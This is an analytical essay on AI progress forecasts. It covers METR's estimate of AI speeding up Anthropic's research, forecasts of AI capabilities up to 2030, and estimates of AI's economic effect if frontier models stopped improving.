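According to Zvi, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude could lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In February 2026, before these figures came out, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple model to predict 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. Todd's extrapolation uses only a few months of ratings and assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate. That assumption is doubtful because the models in METR's November tests were weak at tasks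 that needed judgement.

Code output is another measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Suppose researchers had spent half their time coding, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before. Even if coding took no time, their output of useful code could only double. An eightfold rise suggests that people found ways to use more code in place of other work.

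One reader objected that because each test now takes less effort, a team may test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. The extra code would then be worth much less than the old code. Kwa presented the argument as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with it. Either way, he was estimating the gain to individual researchers, which is little help in predicting how soon a better model will arrive.

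### Is the loop too weak?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, came to a much more sceptical conclusion about six weeks before METR's report. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

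Naam argues that progress keeps getting harder, so developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace, and may soon need better AI as well. In the model above, A^β rises as methods improve, and AI labour may be raising R^λ only enough to keep up. If so, AI could be contributing a lot even while the trend on Epoch's index stays steady, but no explosion would follow. He also cites OpenAI's low success rates on real research tasks as evidence that the loop is weak.

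If Naam's factor of 5 to 10 means the same thing as the strength s in the model, he puts s at 0.1 to 0.2, which would make methods improve only 10 to 25 per cent faster. METR's central estimate implies a much larger effect. If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling, it made Anthropic's overall progress 1.8 times as fast. Given the past rates that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, with compute growing fourfold a year and methods improving 3.5-fold, that speedup would require methods to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before. If that pace lasted, s would be about 0.6, well above Naam's range but still below the threshold.

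Naam and METR could both be partly right. AI tools seem to have gone from modestly to very useful for research within a year, and a sudden increase in labour speeds up progress for a while even if the feedback loop is weak. In that case, Naam's scepticism would be correct about the long run, and METR would have measured a temporary boost. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while Naam is more interested in work that resembles a researcher's real job.

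METR's report is nevertheless the best answer so far to Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, although METR did not write it as a reply. The report surprised several people who take the loop seriously. According to Zvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, objects in his introduction that the case depends on many assumptions. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly even without an explosion. That may be true for people who use AI, but if compute growth slows, even a feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion could determine how much of the current pace continues.

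### Could it make up for slower compute growth?

The table applies METR's range to the slowdowns in the previous section. A pace of 1 is Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The calculation assumes that AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up, that progress in capabilities otherwise slows in proportion to compute growth, and that AI's contribution continues through the slowdown.

| METR's estimate of the speed-up | Pace with AI's part only | If compute growth falls from fourfold to threefold a year | If it falls to twofold |
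|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 times | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

On these figures, AI would roughly offset the milder slowdown even at the bottom of METR's range. It would nearly offset a halving of compute growth at the central estimate, but not at the bottom.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI's contribution continues. AIs that do research run on the same chips that the company needs for experiments, training and customers. METR studied Anthropic while Anthropic's spending on compute was rising about fourfold a year, so the lack of a bottleneck there is weak evidence about a company whose supply of compute is growing half as fast. Other developers may also have gained less from AI, as METR's lower estimate for all of them suggests.

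A mild slowdown in compute growth would therefore probably not slow the leading companies much over the next year or two. Halving the growth rate probably would slow them, though by less than half at first. If compute stopped growing, progress would eventually fade unless the loop passed its threshold, and there is no good evidence that it has.

To judge whether AI that does AI research is keeping progress going, we can compare how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls with the growth of experimental compute and the number of human researchers. This is a better measure than capability scores alone, which also rise when a company trains with more compute. If methods improved faster each year while experimental compute and the number of researchers grew no faster, AI's contribution would be more than offsetting the rising difficulty of research. The evidence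 would be especially good if this continued after compute growth had slowed. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories report how they divide their compute, which would supply some of the necessary data.

Amodei's proposal to keep very capable new models out of AI research for a time could also be used to test how much they speed up that research. Anthropic's 14-day trial is probably too short to show any effect on the next model. If a law required 60 to 90 days, as he suggests, a company could compare how quickly its researchers improved their methods with and without the new model.

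## What do forecasters expect by 2030, compared with recent years?

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will improve faster or more slowly up to 2030 than it did from 2023 to 2026. A panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave dates that imply a sharp slowdown. A small group that builds detailed models of AI progress expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Official scenarios range from a stall to AI that outperforms people, and none is identified as the most likely.

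### The OECD's four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used these scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment for governments by more than 100 experts.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it happens | Software tasks they complete half the time |
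|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Do tasks of a few hours, but need detailed instructions and checking | Larger training runs stop helping, investment drops or no new methods appear | 4 hours |
| Slowdown | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks of hours or days | Scaling brings smaller gains, so investors hold back | 2 days |
| Continuation | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with general direction from people | Compute and data keep growing, and developers largely fix weak memory and learning | 24 days |
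| Acceleration | Match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work, but mostly lag in physical work | New breakthroughs, and AI contributes more to AI research | More than a month |

The OECD paper compares a stall in AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. It compares a slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s.

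The task lengths come from a simple extrapolation, which starts with a software horizon of 137 minutes in 2025 and doubles it every seven months. In a stall, the horizon doubles once more and stops. In a slowdown, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last, and in an acceleration each takes 10 per cent less time. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary, but it strongly affects the arrival date. At 3 per cent, the acceleration scenario would arrive in 2034. At 30 per cent, it would arrive in 2027, because the doublings would take 7 months, then 4.9, then 3.4, and all of them together would total less than two years.

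The paper gives no probabilities, but the experts consulted for it mostly expected something like the slowdown or continuation scenario. They had little confidence in their predictions and thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly groups five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, and the names of its scenarios are already misleading. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, four times the horizon in the OECD's stall scenario. The continuation scenario has a horizon of 24 days, which is 576 hours of work because the OECD counts 24 hours to a day. To grow from 16 hours to 576 by mid-2030, the horizon would have to double about every ten months, whereas METR's trend since 2023 is a doubling every 4.3 months. Progress could therefore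 slow to less than half its recent rate and still count as "continuing" in the OECD's sense.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The best recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran from 20 April to 11 May. It covered AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

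Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

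People often quote the 2050 date for AGI without its condition. Multiplying the conditional chances by the 80 per cent chance that the condition holds gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until the late 2050s.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. During the survey, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings. The experts' date implies about three years per doubling and the superforecasters' date about a year and a half, while recent doublings have taken roughly four months.

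That comparison is slightly unfair, because the best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. From there, the experts' forecasts imply a doubling time of about 21 months and the superforecasters' about 11 months, which is still a marked slowdown.

In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, assuming that science continued without major disruption. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, the system must also be able to assemble a model car. The median date for a weaker version that needs no robot was August 2028.

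### Forecasts of a takeoff in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasts of very fast progress. Its August model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), predicts when a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It starts from the "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes those engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If the uplift is u now and must reach U, and u − 1 doubles every D months, the wait in months is

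D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were u = 2, D = 5 and U = 20, which give 21 months, or spring 2028. If u is instead 1.04, his rough lower bound for today's uplift, the wait is 45 months. The date therefore depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, which are weak evidence, but he got similar dates by extrapolating time horizons and AI companies' revenue instead.

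METR's report on Anthropic then changed the group's view within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company would rather rely entirely on such AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 per cent chance of one arriving before 2029.

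In August the group thought progress was running at 70–90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November it thought AI was already speeding up research by an amount the scenario didn't reach until five months later. Most of this change came from one report with a range of 1.3 to 3. The group warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow governments would arrive within a year, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). He cited METR's report and a month in which AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligence might arrive as soon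 as 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and thought some people were overreacting. Several of these forecasters relied on the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

### Faster, slower or the same?

The table compares each forecast with METR's trend since 2023.

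| Forecast | Date | Result | Progress to 2030, compared with 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts consulted by Hobbs and colleagues | 2025 | Slowdown or continuation scenario | Slower |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030 | Much slower |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same by 2028 | Slower |
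| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Cannot be translated |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines better at every task by 2047 | Cannot be translated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI in October 2032 | Cannot be translated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Faster |
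| Zvi | November 2026 | The same, at under 50% | Probably faster |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, at about 33% | About a one-in-three chance of much faster |

A forecaster's date for AGI doesn't show how fast they expect AI to progress unless they also say how much more progress AGI requires. Someone who expects AGI in 2047 could think that progress will soon slow, or that it will continue without slowing but AGI requires much more of it.

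In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that the median expert put the probability at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. With so few participants, one or two different answers could have changed either median considerably. The survey also came more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

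### How likely is a winter or a stall?

There are surprisingly few numerical estimates. In 2023, an AI governance researcher put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5 per cent, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. The researcher argued mainly that earlier winters had followed a failure to produce impressive results, whereas people were already using the new models widely. Unmet expectations need not cause investment to collapse. By 2023, public interest in driverless cars had faded, but investment in them seemed to have held up.

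This definition is looser than the test in this report's first section, because a single bad year would satisfy it. If the 5 per cent estimate is right, a three-year fall should be even less likely. But the estimate predates both the spending boom and the market fall of 2026, so a reasonable estimate today would probably be higher.

There is even less information about how likely a stall is. The OECD calls it plausible and gives no number. Bengio considers a stall possible but less likely than continued progress. The 30 per cent that 80,000 Hours leaves for "everything else" also covers steady progress that reaches transformative AI after 2036, so it is not the probability of a stall. Late AGI dates don't indicate whether a stall is expected either, since AGI in 2050 is compatible with a winter in 2028 or with none.

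### How good have past forecasts been?

Forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve on specific tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute presented this result as especially surprising, so the typical error was smaller.

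Forecasters have underestimated progress in other cases too. The *International AI Safety Report* cites experts who gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the much harder Tier 4 problems in September 2026. The spring panel expected the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 3.4 hours, and Mythos Preview had almost reached that before the survey closed.

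Forecasts of broad change have more often been too fast. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was much more accurate over its first sixteen months, but the team's August review found that progress was still behind the scenario. Their biggest error was expecting the public to care about AI much sooner than it did. China had not brought its AI projects together as predicted, and American developers' security was worse than expected.

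*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but plans should not rely heavily on a date that moves by more than a year within a few months.

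These errors are only modest evidence about 2030. Many of the misses on mathematics and software probably share one cause, the unexpected success of reasoning models, so they should not count as independent mistakes. A forecaster who underestimated scores on mathematics tests may still be right that AI will take a long time to learn a lawyer's whole job. The record justifies moving the panel's dates for eight-hour software tasks earlier, but it is a much weaker reason to move its AGI date by the same proportion.

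### Why the dates are decades apart

Much of the gap comes from different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good at one kind of work, while the panel's AGI must beat excellent professionals in every office job at a limited cost. The OECD's AGI would also need human-level robots. A forecaster can consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher before 2030 and the OECD's AGI much later.

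Wording also matters when the definitions are nearly the same. The AI Impacts survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when this would be true of every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close. The researchers gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Many of them clearly had no settled view of the date, so a difference of twenty years between two surveys may mean little.

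The Forecasting Research Institute's question asks whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists. A forecaster might expect AGI in 2040 but agreement some years later. Readers can easily miss this kind of framing. The institute itself had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after misdescribing another question that asked people to predict the panel's answers.

Forecasts also depend on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If its forecasters gave a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and a 30 per cent chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance would be 42 per cent. The same view of the technology can therefore produce a forecast above or below 50 per cent, depending on whether the forecast includes the chance of a slowdown.

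Some headlines use the most likely year for AGI instead of the median. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The median is later because AGI could arrive many decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it.

Forecasters who share a model can still disagree about how far to trust trends. A member of the AI Futures Project writes that the biggest remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo about automated coding is probably a matter of intuition. Kokotajlo feels that extending the progress of coding agents leads to automated coding in 2027 or 2028, while his colleague feels it will take longer.

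Forecasts for eight-hour software tasks are the clearest case of disagreement about facts, because the milestone is precisely defined and doesn't depend on a long chain of conditions. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's level, it would have passed eight hours in autumn 2026, but the median expert said 2030. If METR can build enough long tasks to test this, it can settle the question within a year or two, well before anyone can check a forecast of AGI in 2050.

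## How much would today's AI change the economy if progress stopped?

If nobody ever trained a better model than those of late 2026, AI would probably still change the economy for another ten or twenty years. Most firms have barely started using it, and a technology takes much longer to spread through firms and households than to invent. Estimates of how much current models could add to American output over ten years range from about 1 to about 20 per cent. A gain of several per cent looks most plausible.

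In this thought experiment, only the most capable models stop improving. Companies can still build products around existing models, train smaller models that match them, and buy better chips.

### Electric motors and the productivity lag

Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. David (1990) pointed out that in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

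In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later many used "group drive", with one motor for each cluster of machines. The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. Devine concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that the extra output from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

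Owners waited because their old factories still worked, and scrapping them didn't pay. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, as David explains in passages quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

The gains from electrification eventually showed up in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. But higher wages also gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher,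 relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Because the forty-year lag is one case and depended on its circumstances, it would be a mistake to apply it to AI as a rule.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also understate the early benefits. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend a lot of time redesigning work, training people and cleaning up data. This is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the firm benefits from assets that the statistics never recorded.

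Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to reorganising its work around AI. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity seems to drop by 10 per cent. When the reorganisation is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units a year. Measured productivity has risen 28 per cent from its low point, but the real improvement is 15 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to computer hardware and software and found that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official measure. But the theory is easy to misuse, because productivity figures look weak in a technology's early years whether or not it will eventually raise productivity.

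### Cheaper models and better tools

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 reported that matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Much of that drop came from smaller, better-trained models, which developers could keep making for some time after the most capable models stopped improving.

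Better chips alone would also make a large difference. If the computation a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, a job that costs $10 in computing today would cost about 31 cents in ten years. Users would also notice the savings more than they have so far. Newer models write many more tokens for each task, which has offset much of the benefit of cheaper tokens, but a frozen model's token use per task would not grow this way.

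Cheap computing helps less when people have to check the work. If a job takes $10 of computing and an employee spends $20 of working time checking it, making the computing almost free lowers the total only from $30 to about $20.

Better ways of using a model can help where lower prices don't. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features. Anthropic (2026) found another example in a sample of real use, mostly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR estimated that this model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours. In Anthropic's sample, the equivalent figure was about 3.5 hours for businesses using the model through their own software and about 19 hours in Anthropic's chat application.

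Some of this difference is real, because people in a chat can break a long job into steps and correct mistakes as they go. But they also choose tasks they expect Claude to succeed at, and Claude judged its own success. The 19-hour figure comes from extending a straight line beyond the data.

### Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) contains the best-known low estimate. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which

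gain in TFP = share of the economy's work affected × average cost saving on that work

If a tenth of the economy's work became 5 per cent cheaper, for example, TFP would rise by 0.5 per cent.

Acemoglu started from an estimate that language models and the software built on them could help with about 20 per cent of the economy's work. He then assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23 per cent of that work within ten years, or about 4.6 per cent of all work in the economy.

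For the saving, he averaged two early results, 40 per cent from an experiment with writing tasks and 14 per cent from a study of customer-support staff. That gives 27 per cent off labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected work, so the total saving is 0.144. The result is

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66 per cent over the whole ten years, less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu thinks even this could be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

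The 23 per cent is the weakest number because it comes from research on computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for a custom system, and depends on prices that have since fallen. If using AI became worthwhile for all of the 20 per cent, the same formula would give 2.9 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his result.

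*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channel, AI's effect on research and development, and that even modest changes in R&D could double productivity growth. That is a fair criticism of a paper about AI's whole effect on the economy. It has less force if the models stop improving, although researchers would keep finding uses for existing models.

### Anthropic's estimate from real conversations

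Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives a much higher figure. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and using Claude saved 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic then weighted the savings by each kind of work's share of the country's wages, and counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample.

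If every American firm adopted these models over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster. That would double its recent growth rate and leave output about 20 per cent higher by the end than it would otherwise be. Total factor productivity would grow about 1.1 points a year faster, about 16 times the gain Acemoglu estimates.

Anthropic's total is equivalent to Claude saving 80 per cent of the time on about 11 per cent of the country's work. The table starts with Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them with Anthropic's.

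| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% |
| Anthropic's share of work (11% instead of 4.6%) | 1.6% |
| Anthropic's time saving (80% instead of 27%) | 4.0% |
| Both | 9.6% |
| Both, with Anthropic's higher labour share | 10.8% |

The time saved on each task makes the most difference. It raises the result sixfold, although 80% is only about three times 27%, because Anthropic uses the logarithm of the speedup. A task that takes 80% less time is done five times as fast, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, about twice 0.8.

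Suppose someone spends half of an eight-hour day on tasks that AI makes five times as fast. If they keep the same mix of tasks, the day's work takes 4.8 hours, so they are 1.67 times as productive. The logarithmic formula gives 2.24 times because it assumes they do more of the work that AI has sped up. A programmer might do that, but a teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom.

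In January 2026, Anthropic revised its estimate to allow for such bottlenecks and for tasks that Claude fails. The table shows the extra growth in labour productivity, in percentage points a year.

| Assumption | Chat application | Businesses' own software |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |
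| Workers can easily switch to faster tasks | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Original method, counting rare tasks | about 5 | – |

The last row shows how much the result depends on which tasks Anthropic counts. Its new sample of a million conversations included many more rare tasks. Anthropic left out the rarest and chose a cut-off that reproduced the earlier 1.8, so the match between the two samples doesn't independently confirm that figure.

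The time savings are doubtful too. Claude has no data on how long people spend checking or correcting its work after a conversation ends. Randomised trials have mostly found savings smaller than 80 per cent. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take matched the recorded times only moderately well, though nearly as well as the developers' own estimates.

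Anthropic's most believable estimates are those that allow for both failures and bottlenecks, at 0.6 to 0.8 points a year. They still imply a TFP gain five to seven times Acemoglu's. They assume universal adoption within ten years, which is optimistic, and slower adoption would lower them. But they are based on the models of late 2025, and those of late 2026 succeed at much longer tasks.

### What has shown up so far

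The AI100 panel wrote in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports that the panel found no effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Adoption is still early. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to August 2026 figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok.

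Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This fits the J-curve, but it would also happen if the agents were not much use. Profits are also an imperfect test, because competition can force companies to pass real savings on to customers.

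Software should show the benefits first, since programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may improve the software without adding releases. But reviewing code, deciding what to build and finding users still take people's time, so the result looks much like Anthropic's bottlenecks.

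The clearest sign of AI's effect on the labour market is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

The cause is disputed. In their original 2025 study, the three economists compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a firm shrinking overall would not explain the gap. Sceptics point out that the decline began around the end of 2022, when hardly any employer had reorganised work around ChatGPT. Interest rates were rising then, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, which could have affected junior programmers much more than other staff at the same firm.

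AI probably explains more of the gap now than it did in 2023, because the gap has persisted while the tools have become much better at junior work. If the models stopped improving, an AI effect should keep spreading as more firms adopt the tools, whereas a hiring slump should end when borrowing becomes cheaper and companies need staff again.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the pace of economic change will depend on how quickly AI spreads through the economy, whether or not the most advanced models keep improving. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that its effects will be large but slow to arrive, as electricity's were.

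In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. Inventors produce a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters find uses for those products, and finally people and organisations change how they work. Rapid progress in the first stage doesn't necessarily speed up the others. A benchmark can show that a model is capable without showing that a product built on it is useful or reliable. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, summarises the argument as being that more chips cannot speed up the people who have to carry out the later stages.

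Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in adopting AI where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital can learn how a system behaves with real patients only by using it on some of them, so it has to start carefully, and regulators and insurers will want evidence at each step. Driverless cars needed many years of such testing after the first impressive demonstrations.

They also doubt that people are adopting AI unusually fast. In a survey from August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults said they used generative AI, a level that personal computers took much longer to reach. But most used it only occasionally, and it assisted with between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Trying a free website is also a much smaller commitment than buying a computer was in the 1980s.

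On this view, a stall in capabilities would hardly affect the economy for years, because firms have not yet made full use of the models they already have. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that interest in their thesis surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. The thesis is about how societies absorb technology, so one release is weak evidence for or against it.

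The best reply is that AI needs far less new equipment than electricity did. A firm with computers and an internet connection can start using it the same day. If the Census figure kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI in less than five years, while electric motors took about twenty to go from supplying 5 per cent of factories' power to 50 per cent. But this comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading, because a firm counts as a user even if only a few employees draft letters with it. Software engineering is better evidence, because AI took over a large part of the actual work there within about two years.

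*AI is not normal technology* accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology. Much of this disagreement depends on whether firms will need to reorganise less as models improve. Firms had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI could learn how an office works and fit in as a new employee does, leaving the firm with much less to change.

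If the models stopped improving, firms would have to do the adapting themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be right about how quickly that happens. A stall might speed it up a little, since firms would no longer have a reason to put off large projects until the next model came out.

### What a stall would leave undone

Much work would stay roughly as it is. Restaurants, construction, retail and hands-on health care contribute little to Anthropic's estimate because few of their tasks appear in its data. By January 2026, Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 per cent of occupations, but often not for the tasks that take up most of the workday. It helped with half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not with the laboratory work that takes most of the time. By contrast, Claude covered only two of a data-entry clerk's nine tasks, but one of them made up most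 of the job.

Reliability would also remain a problem. Claude succeeded, by its own assessment, at 66 per cent of tasks that required a college education. The models of late 2026 would have a higher success rate, and better tools and checking would raise it further. But firms would still need people to supervise long or unusual jobs, and the supervisors' time would limit how much work firms could hand over to AI.

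The gains would also end once firms had adopted the models and reorganised around them. Output would be higher, but its growth would return to the old rate. If AI added 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, the middle of Anthropic's most cautious estimates, ten years of diffusion would make American workers about 7 per cent more productive than they would have been without it. At the recent growth rate of 1.8 per cent a year, productivity would rise that much in about four years without AI.

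## Would AGI still be transformative if it arrived gradually?

AGI could take several decades to spread through the economy and still change society as much as the industrial revolution did. That revolution was also gradual, and output per person in Britain grew by less than 1 per cent a year during its first decades. A slow arrival would make it harder to meet the growth threshold for transformative AI, because that threshold depends on the speed of the change as well as its size.

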